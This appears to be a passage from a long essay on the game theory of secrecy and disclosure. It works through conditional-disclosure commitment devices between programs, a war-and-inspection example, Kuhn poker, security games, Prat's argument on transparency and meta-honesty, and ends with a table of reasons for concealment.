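Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also see a weak point in its defences, which is in one of two places. Suppose a sneak attack on the right place gains country 1 0.2 and costs country 2 0.2, while an attack on the wrong place costs country 1 0.3. Country 1 won't attack if it has to guess. After an inspection, it would offer a strong country 2 0.7 and attack as well, leaving it with 0.5. So a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out and fights. (Inspectors who could check only the army would solve the problem, like the accountant who certified the firm's profits but not its customers.)

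Now consider a deal in which country 1 doesn't attack and gives country 2 a share of 0.75 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak.

| | Without a deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Country 2, if strong | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Country 2, if weak | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Country 1, on average | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Everyone gains, but whether the countries can make the deal work depends on what they can commit to and what they can prove.

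### Commitment without proof

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies players who have no private information and can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends this to players who have private information but can't prove it. Forges finds that these players can reach only incentive-compatible outcomes.

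The deal fails this test, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and take 0.75. To deter it, the countries would have to follow most claims of strength with war, which is worse for a weak country than for a strong one. If the shares stay at 0.75 and 0.25, they have to fight after ten in every eleven such claims. A weak country 2 that claimed to be strong would then average

10/11 × 0.2 + 1/11 × 0.75 = 0.25,

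which is what it gets by being honest. The countries would avoid very few wars.

### Proof shown to everyone

Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, study contracts that refer to one another. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, point out that Forges avoids infinite regress by restricting the contracts players can use. Peters and Szentes instead allow players any contract they can define in a formal language.

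In a 2009 draft, Peters and Szentes give the example of Pennsylvania, which exempts out-of-state residents who work there from its tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. A reciprocal law is one that exempts residents of states with a reciprocal law, so the definition is circular. Peters and Szentes solve this by numbering every possible text. A law can't quote its own number, because adding the number would change the text. But suppose text number 500 is a template that reads "exempt a state if its law is what you get by writing x into text number x". Replacing x with 500 produces a law that exempts the states whose law is what you get by writing 500 into text number 500, which is that same law.

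When players have no secrets, contracts like this can support any outcome that gives everyone at least their threat point. The contracts support fewer outcomes than a central designer could if players have private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that this is because the contracts disclose each player's type unconditionally, so anyone a player tries to punish can exploit that player.

The war example shows how this can happen, even with proof. Suppose country 2 will fight if country 1 breaks the deal, but lets in the inspectors regardless of what country 1 has committed to. If country 1 breaks the deal, it gets 0.45 on average from the war, plus another 0.2 because it knows where the weak point is and can attack there. The total of 0.65 is more than the 0.60 it would get by keeping the deal. Country 1 would keep a peaceful deal only if it got at least 0.65, which would leave country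 2 with no share of the gains from peace.

Under conditional disclosure, country 2 lets in the inspectors only if country 1's device, such as a program that acts for it, commits country 1 to the deal. If country 1 submits any other device, it has to fight without knowing where the weak point is and gets only 0.45, so it does better to accept the deal.

### The folk theorem

A folk theorem shows that players can sustain any outcome that meets certain minimal conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem has two:

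- A payoff is **feasible** if some joint policy produces it. The policy assigns everyone's actions for each combination of types, and it may use a random signal that all the players can see.
- A payoff is **interim individually rational** if the other players could punish anyone who broke the deal so that no type of that player would expect more than the deal gives it. The punishment can depend on the punishers' types, but not on the type of the player they are punishing, who doesn't know their types either.

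In symbols, if x(t) is what a player of type t gets from the deal, the second condition is

x(t) ≥ the maximum over actions a of E[u(a, punishment) | t], for every type t.

Country 1 can hurt country 2 most by offering it nothing and attacking one of the two places at random. This leaves a strong country 2 with 0.6 and a weak one with 0.1. Country 2 can hurt country 1 most by fighting regardless of the offer, which leaves country 1 with 0.45. The deal gives country 1 and both types of country 2 more than these amounts.

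These figures also show why Forges's players can't be sure of peace in this example. Without proof, a peaceful deal has to give both types of country 2 the same share. A strong country 2 needs at least 0.6, but country 1 will give up at most 0.55.

The theorem is that the equilibrium payoffs of the commitment game are exactly those that meet the two conditions, whether or not they are incentive compatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that this includes every efficient payoff, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, but the payoff must also be individually rational. For example, giving country 2 the whole territory would be efficient, but country 1 would rather fight.

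To prove that players can reach any such payoff, DiGiovanni and Clifton have each player submit an agreed device with two instructions:

1. Show your type to every player who submitted the agreed device, and to nobody else.
2. If everyone submitted the agreed device, play your part in the deal. If one player didn't, play your part in punishing that player.

If all players comply, they see one another's types and can carry out the deal. A weak country 2 can't collect the strong country's share, because its device shows its true type. If one player submits a different device, the others still see one another's types, which is all they need to coordinate the punishment. They punish that player even if its device would have disclosed and acted in the same way. By the second condition, no type of that player can expect to gain by doing so.

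This last step is why punishers must hide their types from the player they are punishing. If country 2 fights but reveals its weak point, country 1 expects 0.65 instead of 0.45, and the punishment no longer deters it. An agent therefore has to disclose its type to players who keep the deal, but not to those who break it.

The proof in the other direction is shorter. If an equilibrium gave some type less than it could guarantee itself no matter how the others punished it, that type would do better by submitting a device that ignored the others and took its best action, so the original devices could not have been in equilibrium.

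The theorem also avoids the limit Myerson and Satterthwaite found on trade between a buyer and a seller. If both can prove their values, they can commit to trade at the price halfway between those values whenever the buyer's is higher. Anyone who submits a different device gets no trade. For example, a seller who values the good at 0.4 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 trade at 0.5, although without proof or a subsidy they wouldn't trade even under the best mechanism.

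DiGiovanni and Clifton take another example from Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, as they might when lobbying for a licence. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The firms could prove their values, but in one equilibrium neither does, and each bids half the square of its value. Firms with values of 0.8 and 0.6 bid 0.32 and 0.18, so the winner gains 0.48 and the loser loses 0.18. With conditional disclosure, they can agree that the firm with the higher value will bid 0.01 and the other nothing. The winner then gains 0.79, and the loser loses nothing. The agreement depends on proof because the firm with the lower value would otherwise claim to have the higher one.

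### Candour that depends on concealment

In these equilibria, every agent discloses everything to the others. But each would have concealed its type from anyone who submitted a different device, and this makes it safe to disclose. An observer who saw only the agents' actions might mistake this policy for full candour. If country 2 switched to full candour, country 1 would break the deal.

This kind of concealment also doesn't reveal a country's type, because strong and weak countries alike hide theirs from a country that won't commit to the deal. Premise 3 of the argument for full candour, that listeners take silence as bad news, therefore doesn't hold here.

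Simpler arrangements can work when only one side has a secret. Country 1 could publicly bind itself not to attack, and to give Country 2 0.75 if it proves it is strong and 0.25 otherwise. Country 2 could then decide whether to let in the inspectors. If each country had a weak point, each would want the other to disclose first. Conditional devices solve this because neither country has to go first.

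Country 1 must be bound before it sees the proof, because otherwise it would offer only 0.7 and attack the weak point. *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (Forges, 2016) studies a related problem in which players exchange information through cheap talk and can still reject a contract afterwards.

### A program that discloses in return

Like Tennenholtz's matching program, the devices in the proof recognise only exact copies of themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extend Oesterheld's method, in which programs simulate one another, to players with private information. Their program runs the other players' programs to see whether they would disclose and carry out the deal, and if so, it does the same.

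A program may need to know the other players' types before it can choose the right action. Country 1, for example, can't offer the right share until it knows how strong country 2 is. Each program therefore has two functions, one that decides whom to disclose its type to and one that chooses an action. Each function runs the other players' functions, which run further functions in turn.

To end this chain, the programs share a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each level of simulation. If the number for a level is below some small ε, the disclosure functions at that level disclose without checking anyone. When this happens at two levels in a row, the action functions at the upper level have access to everyone's types and carry out the deal without further checks. The simulations run at each earlier level then show the others cooperating, so the functions at that level cooperate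 too.

Two low numbers in a row are certain to come up eventually, but if ε is 5%, this takes 420 levels on average. Each function may also run several others, so the number of simulations can grow exponentially with the number of levels. DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof that the programs finish doesn't show that they finish soon.

If one player submits a different program, it could keep the others simulating forever. To prevent this, the program runs shortened versions of the other players' disclosure functions when the next random number is below ε. These versions stop as soon as they try to call another program. As a result, the program occasionally punishes one that would have cooperated.

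The random numbers also make the program slightly exploitable. If either of the first two is below ε, the program may cooperate with a player who breaks the deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that such a player gains at most

ū × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where ū is the highest payoff any player can get in the game. This is about 11% of ū if ε is 5%, and about 2% if ε is 1%. But reducing ε to 1% raises the average number of levels from 420 to 10,100.

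The program also sometimes discloses to the wrong player, because it shows its type to everyone if the first random number is below ε. With ε at 5%, country 2 would reveal its weak point to a hostile country 1 at least one time in 20.

### Which deal?

Many deals can satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the agents still have to settle on one. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution to the war example gives country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning, which is 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 then gets 0.55 on average, less than the 0.59 it would get if neither side had a device. This is still an equilibrium, because country 1 would get only 0.45 by refusing. The original outcome, with war whenever country 2 is strong, also meets both conditions, so the devices don't guarantee peace.

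If countries disagree about which deal is fair, both can end up worse off. Suppose country 1's device is written for shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and country 2's for 0.8 and 0.3. Neither device recognises the other, so each carries out its punishment. Country 2 hides its type and fights, while country 1 offers nothing and attacks a place at random. Country 1 gets 0.40 on average, and country 2 gets 0.6 if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. Country 1 and both types of country 2 do worse than they would have without devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents will need either to coordinate on a deal or to be flexible about which ones they accept.

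Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call the choice among equilibria an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem. They look for agreements that make everyone better off whichever outcome the players would otherwise have reached. In their example, two countries both claim a newly navigable seaway, and each can send its navy or just announce its claim. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each loses 10.

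If each country expects to get close to 5, no single division will satisfy both. But they can agree to write down what they would have done and let a fixed rule turn their answers into an outcome:

- If both would have announced, each gets 3.2 on average instead of 2.
- If one would have sent its navy, it still gets 5 on average, but the other gets 2 instead of 0.
- If both would have sent their navies, they use a random draw that may call off the war.

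In the first two cases, the countries gain from lotteries that sometimes give one of them the whole seaway, which is worth more undivided. They therefore don't have to agree on who should get the 5. The argument assumes that they play the new game as they would have played the original. It also assumes that they have no secrets about their payoffs, so it doesn't settle how countries that are hiding their strength should choose a deal.

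### Devices that can't read each other

Even if two agents want the same deal, they may not be able to tell. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that developers who don't coordinate may build incompatible devices, particularly if the devices are neural networks that other systems can't read.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes a method in which each agent proposes a move for itself, sees the others' proposals, and then accepts or rejects the joint plan. The plan binds the agents if they all accept it; otherwise, they all choose freely. They don't need to read one another's policies.

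Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, while agents trained independently defected. The trained agents also learned to reject proposals from a player who always proposes to defect. Because mutual defection is still an equilibrium, the researchers added a training penalty for joint plans that leave any agent worse off than it would be without a plan. With this penalty, groups of up to ten agents accepted more than 99% of joint plans in a game where players contribute to a shared fund. However, all agents in this framework see the full state of the game, so the results don't show whether they could learn when to disclose a secret.

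Repeated play may sometimes replace devices. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* studies a class of games that includes public good games. If the players repeat such a game forever, every equilibrium has the same payoffs as one in which they fully reveal their types. But some of these repeated games have no equilibrium, even though the players could reach a cooperative solution with binding commitments.

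### How much trust disclosure needs

Country 2 also has to believe that the device it reads is the one that will control country 1. Suppose that with probability f it isn't, and country 1 will use the inspectors' findings to make the lowest acceptable offer and attack the weak point. A strong country 2 that discloses then gets 0.5 with probability f and 0.75 otherwise. This is better than the 0.7 it expects from war only if f is below 20%. If the deal gave it 0.71 instead of 0.75, f would have to be below about 5%. A more generous deal therefore lets country 2 disclose with less trust in the device.

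Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what happened, without having to trust code. A court could enforce these commitments, or a country that broke them would lose its reputation. Country 1's main promises are of this kind, because country 2 can see what share country 1 offers and whether it attacks. But country 2 can't check whether country 1 also kept the inspectors' map for its next war.

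## Reasons to conceal that remain when the policy is known

Many ordinary reasons for secrecy, including some in poker, remain when the agent's policy is known, because the agent only needs to hide a fact. For example, a map of a country's weak point is dangerous in an enemy's hands no matter how well the enemy understands how that country behaves. Other reasons, also found in poker, rely on people being wrong about the policy and disappear once it is known.

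### A bluff that everyone expects

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a king, a queen and a jack. Two players each put 1 into the pot and take a card that the other can't see. The first player either bets 1 more or checks (passes). After a bet, the second player can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check, or can bet 1, in which case the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

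One of the first player's best policies is as follows:

- With a king, bet.
- With a queen, check, then call a bet two times in three.
- With a jack, bluff by betting one time in three. Otherwise check, then fold if the other player bets.

Suppose the first player publishes this policy. The second player can then work out the best reply with each card.

With a king, the second player should call any bet and bet after any check. Against a jack, the king wins 2 if the first player bluffs and 1 otherwise, which averages 4/3. Against a queen, it wins 2 if the first player calls and 1 otherwise, which averages 5/3. Averaged over both cases, a king is worth 3/2.

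When the second player holds a queen, the first player has a king in three out of four bets, because the first player bets every king but only a third of jacks. Calling loses 1 on average, the same as folding. After a check, the first player must have a jack, and the second player wins 1. A second player who folds to every bet therefore loses 1 against a king and gains 1/3 on average against a jack, which makes a queen worth −1/3.

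With a jack, the second player loses 1. Bluffing after a check doesn't help, because the first player's queen calls two times in three, and the average is still −1. The three cards are equally likely, so the second player wins

(3/2 − 1/3 − 1) / 3 = 1/18

per hand. The first player would lose this much on average to a perfect opponent even with a secret policy, so publishing it costs nothing.

Now suppose the first player also shows the card, and changes policy to make the best of it. A king wins only 1, because the second player will never put in more money against it. A jack loses 1. A queen should check. The second player then bets with a king and with one jack in three, and the first player loses 1/3 on average, whether by calling or by folding. The average result is

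(1 − 1/3 − 1) / 3 = −1/9,

so showing the card doubles the loss. (If the first player showed the card but kept to the published policy, the loss would be 2/9, because the second player would call every bluff.)

| First player's card | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| King | 7/6 | 1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Average | −1/18 | −1/9 |

The figures for hidden cards assume that the second player also follows a best policy, which includes calling a bet one time in three when holding a queen. The whole difference comes from the king, which earns more when hidden because an opponent with a queen sometimes calls in case the bet is a bluff. The first player therefore wants the opponent to know about the bluffs. No card does better face up, so the first player has no reason to show a good one, and hiding a card isn't taken as a sign of a bad one, whereas silence was for Grossman's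 sellers.

A player with a worse policy might need to hide the policy as well as the card. If the first player bets every jack and the second player wrongly thinks that every bet means a king, the second player always folds queens, and the first player wins 1/18 per hand on average. If the second player knows the policy, they call with every queen, and the first player loses 5/18 per hand on average.

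### Publishing the odds

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*) study two-player games in which a leader announces the probabilities of its moves and a follower then chooses a best reply. They find that the leader does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game where both choose at the same time, roughly because the leader can always announce the probabilities it would have used anyway.

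The leader can also do much better. Suppose a railway charges a fare of 3, and passengers caught without a ticket must pay 30, of which the railway keeps only 3. Checking a passenger costs the railway 1. If passengers expect checks less than 10% of the time, they gain by not paying the fare. Without a commitment, a third of passengers cheat in equilibrium, because if fewer did, checking wouldn't be worth its cost. The railway then makes 2 per passenger. If it commits to checking 10% of trains, and passengers pay when they would gain nothing by cheating, it makes 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 per passenger.

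But the railway must not say which trains it will check. If passengers knew, they would pay only on those trains, and the railway would make 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. An agent that randomises therefore has to keep the random draw secret even if it publishes the odds. Kovařík and colleagues give a similar example, in which a business partner could steal the profits by guessing a four-letter password. A partner who knows only that the owner chose the letters at random has one chance in 456,976 of guessing them, but one who could run the owner's program would see the letters and steal the profits. The owner would expect this and refuse the partnership.

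Hiding the draw can also prevent cooperation. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, describe an investor who could lend $100,000 to a robot's owner. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000, and if it defects, the owner takes her money. She can pay to learn the odds that it will cooperate, but not which it will do. If she pays, the owner can safely lower those odds to 5/6, where lending is worth

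5/6 × 20,000 − 1/6 × 100,000 = 0.

She then can't recover what she paid to look, so in the only equilibrium she doesn't lend. If she could learn the robot's actual move, both could profit.

The result on announcing odds also has limits. In a later version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* shows that a leader able to rule out some of its options without committing to exact odds can end up with less than in the worst equilibrium without any commitment.

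### Patrols and burglars

Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium*, ask whether a defender who moves first should disclose correct information about her defences, incorrect information or none. As Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) summarise the results in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, a defender with no private information should tell the truth if doing so costs no more than hiding it. But if the attacker is unsure about, say, the value of her targets or the cost of defending them, some types of defender do better with secrecy or deception, because they can pass for types that are less attractive to attack.

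*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, by Guo, An and colleagues, illustrates this with a police station that protects three districts. An attacker gains 12 from attacking either of the first two districts when it is unguarded, 2 from attacking the third when it is unguarded, and nothing from attacking a district with a patrol. The police lose whatever the attacker gains. The station has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the rest.

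If the police show how many units they have and have only one, it splits its time between the first two districts, and the police lose 6 on average. If they have two, the units cover each of these districts 7/8 of the time and the third 1/4 of the time, so the attacker expects to gain 1.5 wherever he goes.

Suppose that on days with two units, the police disguise one and always guard both of the first two districts. The attacker always sees one unit. Attacking either of those districts gets him 6 on average if there is really only one unit and nothing if there are two, or 3 overall. This is still more than the 2 he could get in the third district, which has no patrol.

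| Police policy | Days with one unit | Days with two units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every unit | −6 | −1.5 | −3.75 |
| Always show one | −6 | 0 | −3 |

Even if the police published this whole policy, including that they never guard the third district, the attacker would still go to one of the other two, because he can't tell what kind of day it is. Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games of this kind, hiding units is never worse for the police than showing them. In other games, hiding units can be worse. If catching the attacker in the third district were worth 8 to the police, they would do better to show both units and draw him there, for an average gain of 0.5.

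Secrecy may also be short-lived. In one version of the model by Zhuang and colleagues, the attacker learns after each period what the defences were. The defender can then hide or lie about her defences for only one period, because the attacker can compare what she said with what she did.

A defender who chooses a move at random can also reveal partial information about which move was drawn. *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (Li and Zhu, 2022) shows that a leader, here the defender, can gain by using a signalling device to do this, even if the follower also has private information.

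For example, suppose a guard is at a warehouse one night in three. A burglar gains 1 if he breaks in while the guard is away, loses 1 if the guard is there, and gets nothing by leaving. With no other information, he expects to gain 1/3 by breaking in, so he always does, and he succeeds on the two nights in three when the guard is away. Now suppose the owner leaves a light on whenever the guard is there, and also on half of the other nights. When the light is on, the burglar has an even chance of meeting the guard, so he expects to gain nothing by breaking in, and in that case he goes home. He robs the warehouse only when the light is off, which is one night in three.

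The owner gives up some nights to protect others, as the car dealer turned some buyers away. If the burglar doesn't know how often the light is a decoy, he might ignore it. Guo and colleagues therefore doubt that this kind of signalling applies when attackers can't watch for long enough to learn the defender's policy.

### The lowest price a seller would take

A seller's reservation price is the lowest price it would accept. The program with an instruction to accept 60 lost money because its code revealed this price, which is a fact about the seller. A seller can keep its reservation price secret and still let everyone know how it will respond to offers.

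Suppose the buyer values an item at 100 and makes one final offer. The seller's reservation price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and everyone knows that the seller accepts any offer that covers it. If the seller discloses the reservation price, the buyer offers exactly that and keeps the whole gain. If the seller hides it, an offer of p succeeds with probability p/100 and gains the buyer 100 − p when it does, so the buyer's best offer is 50. Sellers with reservation prices below 50 then make a profit, but half of all sales fall through.

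If sellers can prove their reservation prices, a better policy is for those with prices above 50 to reveal them and the rest to stay silent. The buyer then knows that a silent seller's price is below 50, but still does best to offer 50. An offer of 40, for instance, would succeed four times in five and gain the buyer 60 when it did, for an average of 48, while an offer of 50 always succeeds and gains 50.

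| Policy | Sales completed | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the price | All | 0 | 50 |
| Never show it | Half | 12.5 | 25 |
| Show it only if it is above 50 | All | 12.5 | 37.5 |

The seller needs the buyer to know that every seller with a reservation price below 50 stays silent. Otherwise the buyer might read silence as the worst possible news, assume a reservation price near 0, and offer almost nothing. The example is simpler than most negotiations, because the buyer has no secret and can't make a second offer. If the buyer could make one, a seller who accepted 50 today might face a lower offer tomorrow.

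### People who overhear

An agent may have reason to withhold information even from someone it trusts, because others could learn it too. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, calls this the third-party rationale for secrecy. Voters may prefer not to know some military information because hostile countries would also learn it. Shareholders may accept a company keeping an unpatentable process secret from them because competitors would copy it. If a fund published its trades as it made them, others might buy the same shares first.

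An agent can have good reason to delay disclosure even when its policy is public. A fund can announce that it publishes all its holdings after sixty days, the usual delay in a proposal by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Prat discusses. If the fund is buying a million shares at $10 and news of its plan would raise the price by 2%, immediate disclosure could cost it up to $200,000. Disclosing the shares after it has bought them costs much less. Because the delay applies to every holding, it doesn't reveal what the fund is buying.

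Telling only trusted people doesn't always keep information secret. If a company privately tells its investors about a new process and they all buy more shares, competitors can see that something has happened. Delay also hurts the people who have to wait. Prat points out that the fund's investors find it harder to judge the manager, and that managers who publish a snapshot every six months can tidy up their holdings just before it. They can do this because they know the date, so a random date would help for the same reason it helps the railway.

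### Experts who are watched

Prat's own argument for secrecy involves only an expert and an employer. The expert wants to seem capable, and the employer may be better off not seeing what the expert does.

Imagine analysts who decide whether to invest in new companies, half of which succeed. Half of the analysts are good and half are bad, and they don't know which they are. A good analyst always gets a favourable impression of a company that will succeed, but has only a random impression of one that will fail. A bad analyst's impressions are all random. Across 80 companies, analysts who follow their impressions make the right decision 50 times:

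| | Companies | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Good analyst, company succeeds | 20 | 20 |
| Good analyst, company fails | 20 | 10 |
| Bad analyst, company succeeds | 20 | 10 |
| Bad analyst, company fails | 20 | 10 |

If the employer sees only whether each decision turned out to be right, analysts have every reason to follow their impressions. Of the 50 right decisions, 30 came from good analysts, so being right improves an analyst's reputation.

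Now suppose the employer also sees whether the analyst invested. An analyst who turned down a company that succeeded must be bad, since a good one would have recognised it. An analyst who invested in a success is good with probability 2/3. If the company fails, the employer learns nothing about the analyst. Investing is therefore always at least as good for the analyst's reputation, and an analyst with an unfavourable impression will invest anyway, so there is no equilibrium in which analysts follow their impressions. The best remaining outcome for the employer is that all analysts make the same decision whatever they think. They are then right half the time instead of 5/8 of the time, and she no longer learns anything about who is good.

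Prat finds that watching the expert's decisions causes this kind of conformity when one possible impression is a much better sign of ability than the other. But seeing the consequences of those decisions helps the employer. His longer 2002 version of the paper adds that the more the employer gains by promising not to look at the decisions, the more she will want to look afterwards, because they would reveal so much about the expert's ability.

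The employer knows the analysts' policy in both cases, so this reason for secrecy remains even when she can accurately predict what they will do. But the reason applies only if each analyst can form an impression and then ignore it. If the analyst were a program with readable code that she could hold to its published rule, she could choose one that always followed its impressions. Watching its decisions would then do no harm and would help her find out how good it was.

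### Refusing to confirm or deny

A person who won't lie can still protect a secret by refusing to answer, but only if they would also refuse when they had nothing to hide. Christiano's rule permitted a lie when refusing to answer would reveal a friend's job search, but someone who never discusses colleagues' plans doesn't need to lie.

Suppose one colleague in ten is looking for a new job. Refusing every time keeps the questioner's suspicion at 10%, but I could also answer some of the time. To keep the questioner's suspicion after a refusal at a level x, I need

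(1 − x) / x

refusals about colleagues who aren't looking for every refusal about one who is. For a suspicion of 20%, that means four. In a group of 100, with ten people looking for jobs, I would have to refuse about those ten and 40 others, and could truthfully clear the remaining 50.

Rare and serious secrets are harder to protect in this way. If even a 1% suspicion would do damage, I need to refuse more than 99 times when there is nothing to hide for every time there is a secret. Each person with nothing to hide would rather I said so. The good type faces the same temptation in "Keeping to the rule after learning the secret", so the policy needs a commitment, such as a professional rule that forbids any answer.

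Concealment hurts institutions in a similar way. A navy might never say which of its ships carry nuclear weapons. A port that bans such weapons then has to turn away all of the navy's ships or risk admitting one that carries them. If it turns them all away, the ships without nuclear weapons lose access that a denial might have got them.

An agent that keeps a secret must also keep its actions from revealing it. Zhuang and colleagues describe a model by Powell (2007) in which a defender knows how vulnerable each of her targets is. In equilibrium, she ignores this knowledge when she allocates her defences, so that an attacker can't learn which targets are weak by seeing what she protects. The drawback is that she gives some weak targets less protection than she otherwise would.

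### Honesty about when one would lie

Nobody can refuse every question that might be awkward in some other situation. Someone who would decline to say how they were when seriously ill would also have to decline when healthy, or else declining would suggest that they were ill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory, proposed a different standard in the 2018 essay *Meta-Honesty*. People should not lie where a normal, highly honest person wouldn't, and they should be completely honest when someone seriously asks in what kinds of situation they would lie. In return, the questioner shouldn't use such questions to find out particular facts.

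One proposal is to be candid about one's policy while keeping some facts secret. I can tell a friend that I would lie to a murderer about who was in my house. She then knows how far to trust me, but learns nothing about who is there. If the murderer also knows I would lie to him, my saying "nobody's here" leaves him as uncertain as before, provided I would say it whether or not anyone was.

Lying to a listener who knows the policy achieves no more than always refusing to answer would, because the listener learns nothing from either. A lie has an advantage only with people who don't know the policy or who would punish a refusal. The risk of punishment is a good reason to lie to someone like the murderer at the door, who may force his way in if I won't answer. In less extreme cases, the advantage comes mostly from deceiving people who never thought to ask about the policy.

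Answering questions about the policy may also reveal the secret. "Would you lie about the lowest price you'd accept?" is a fair question under Yudkowsky's rule, but "Would you lie about it if it were 60?" could help the questioner work out the price. A person can refuse the narrower question, but must then refuse it whether or not the price is 60, which brings back the problem the proposal was meant to reduce. Hesitation can also reveal information, because people have usually thought hardest about the situations they are actually in.

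Finally, a dishonest person can give the same reassuring answers about when they would lie. Others have little reason to believe most people's answers until reputation supports them, and a lie that nobody discovers can't show that the answers were false. If an agent's code is readable, others can check its answers against the code. The standard therefore suits transparent agents better than the people Yudkowsky wrote it for, as long as their code doesn't also contain the facts they want to conceal.

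### What has to stay hidden

The table also includes three reasons from earlier sections: insurance against turning out to be a bad type, the need to hide a weak point, which kept the inspectors out, and the traveller's wish to hide that he won't pay after the ride.

| Reason for secrecy | What must stay hidden | Does it survive a known policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing well | The card | Yes |
| Bluffing too often | The policy | No |
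| Random checks and patrols | The draw | Yes, and announcing the odds can help |
| Disguising a patrol unit | How many units there are that day | Yes, if the two sides' interests are nearly opposed |
| A decoy light | Whether the guard is there | Yes, and the burglar has to know the policy |
| Getting a better price | The reservation price | Yes, if the published rule doesn't contain it |
| Eavesdroppers | The fact, sometimes only for a while | Yes |
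| Keeping an expert independent | The expert's individual decisions | Yes, unless the expert is bound to the policy |
| Protecting a confidence | Whether there is a secret | Yes, if the answer is the same either way |
| Insurance between types | The agent's type | Yes, if the agent keeps to the rule after learning its type |
| A weak point | Its location | Yes, unless the other side is bound not to exploit it |
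| Breaking a promise after the ride | The policy | No |
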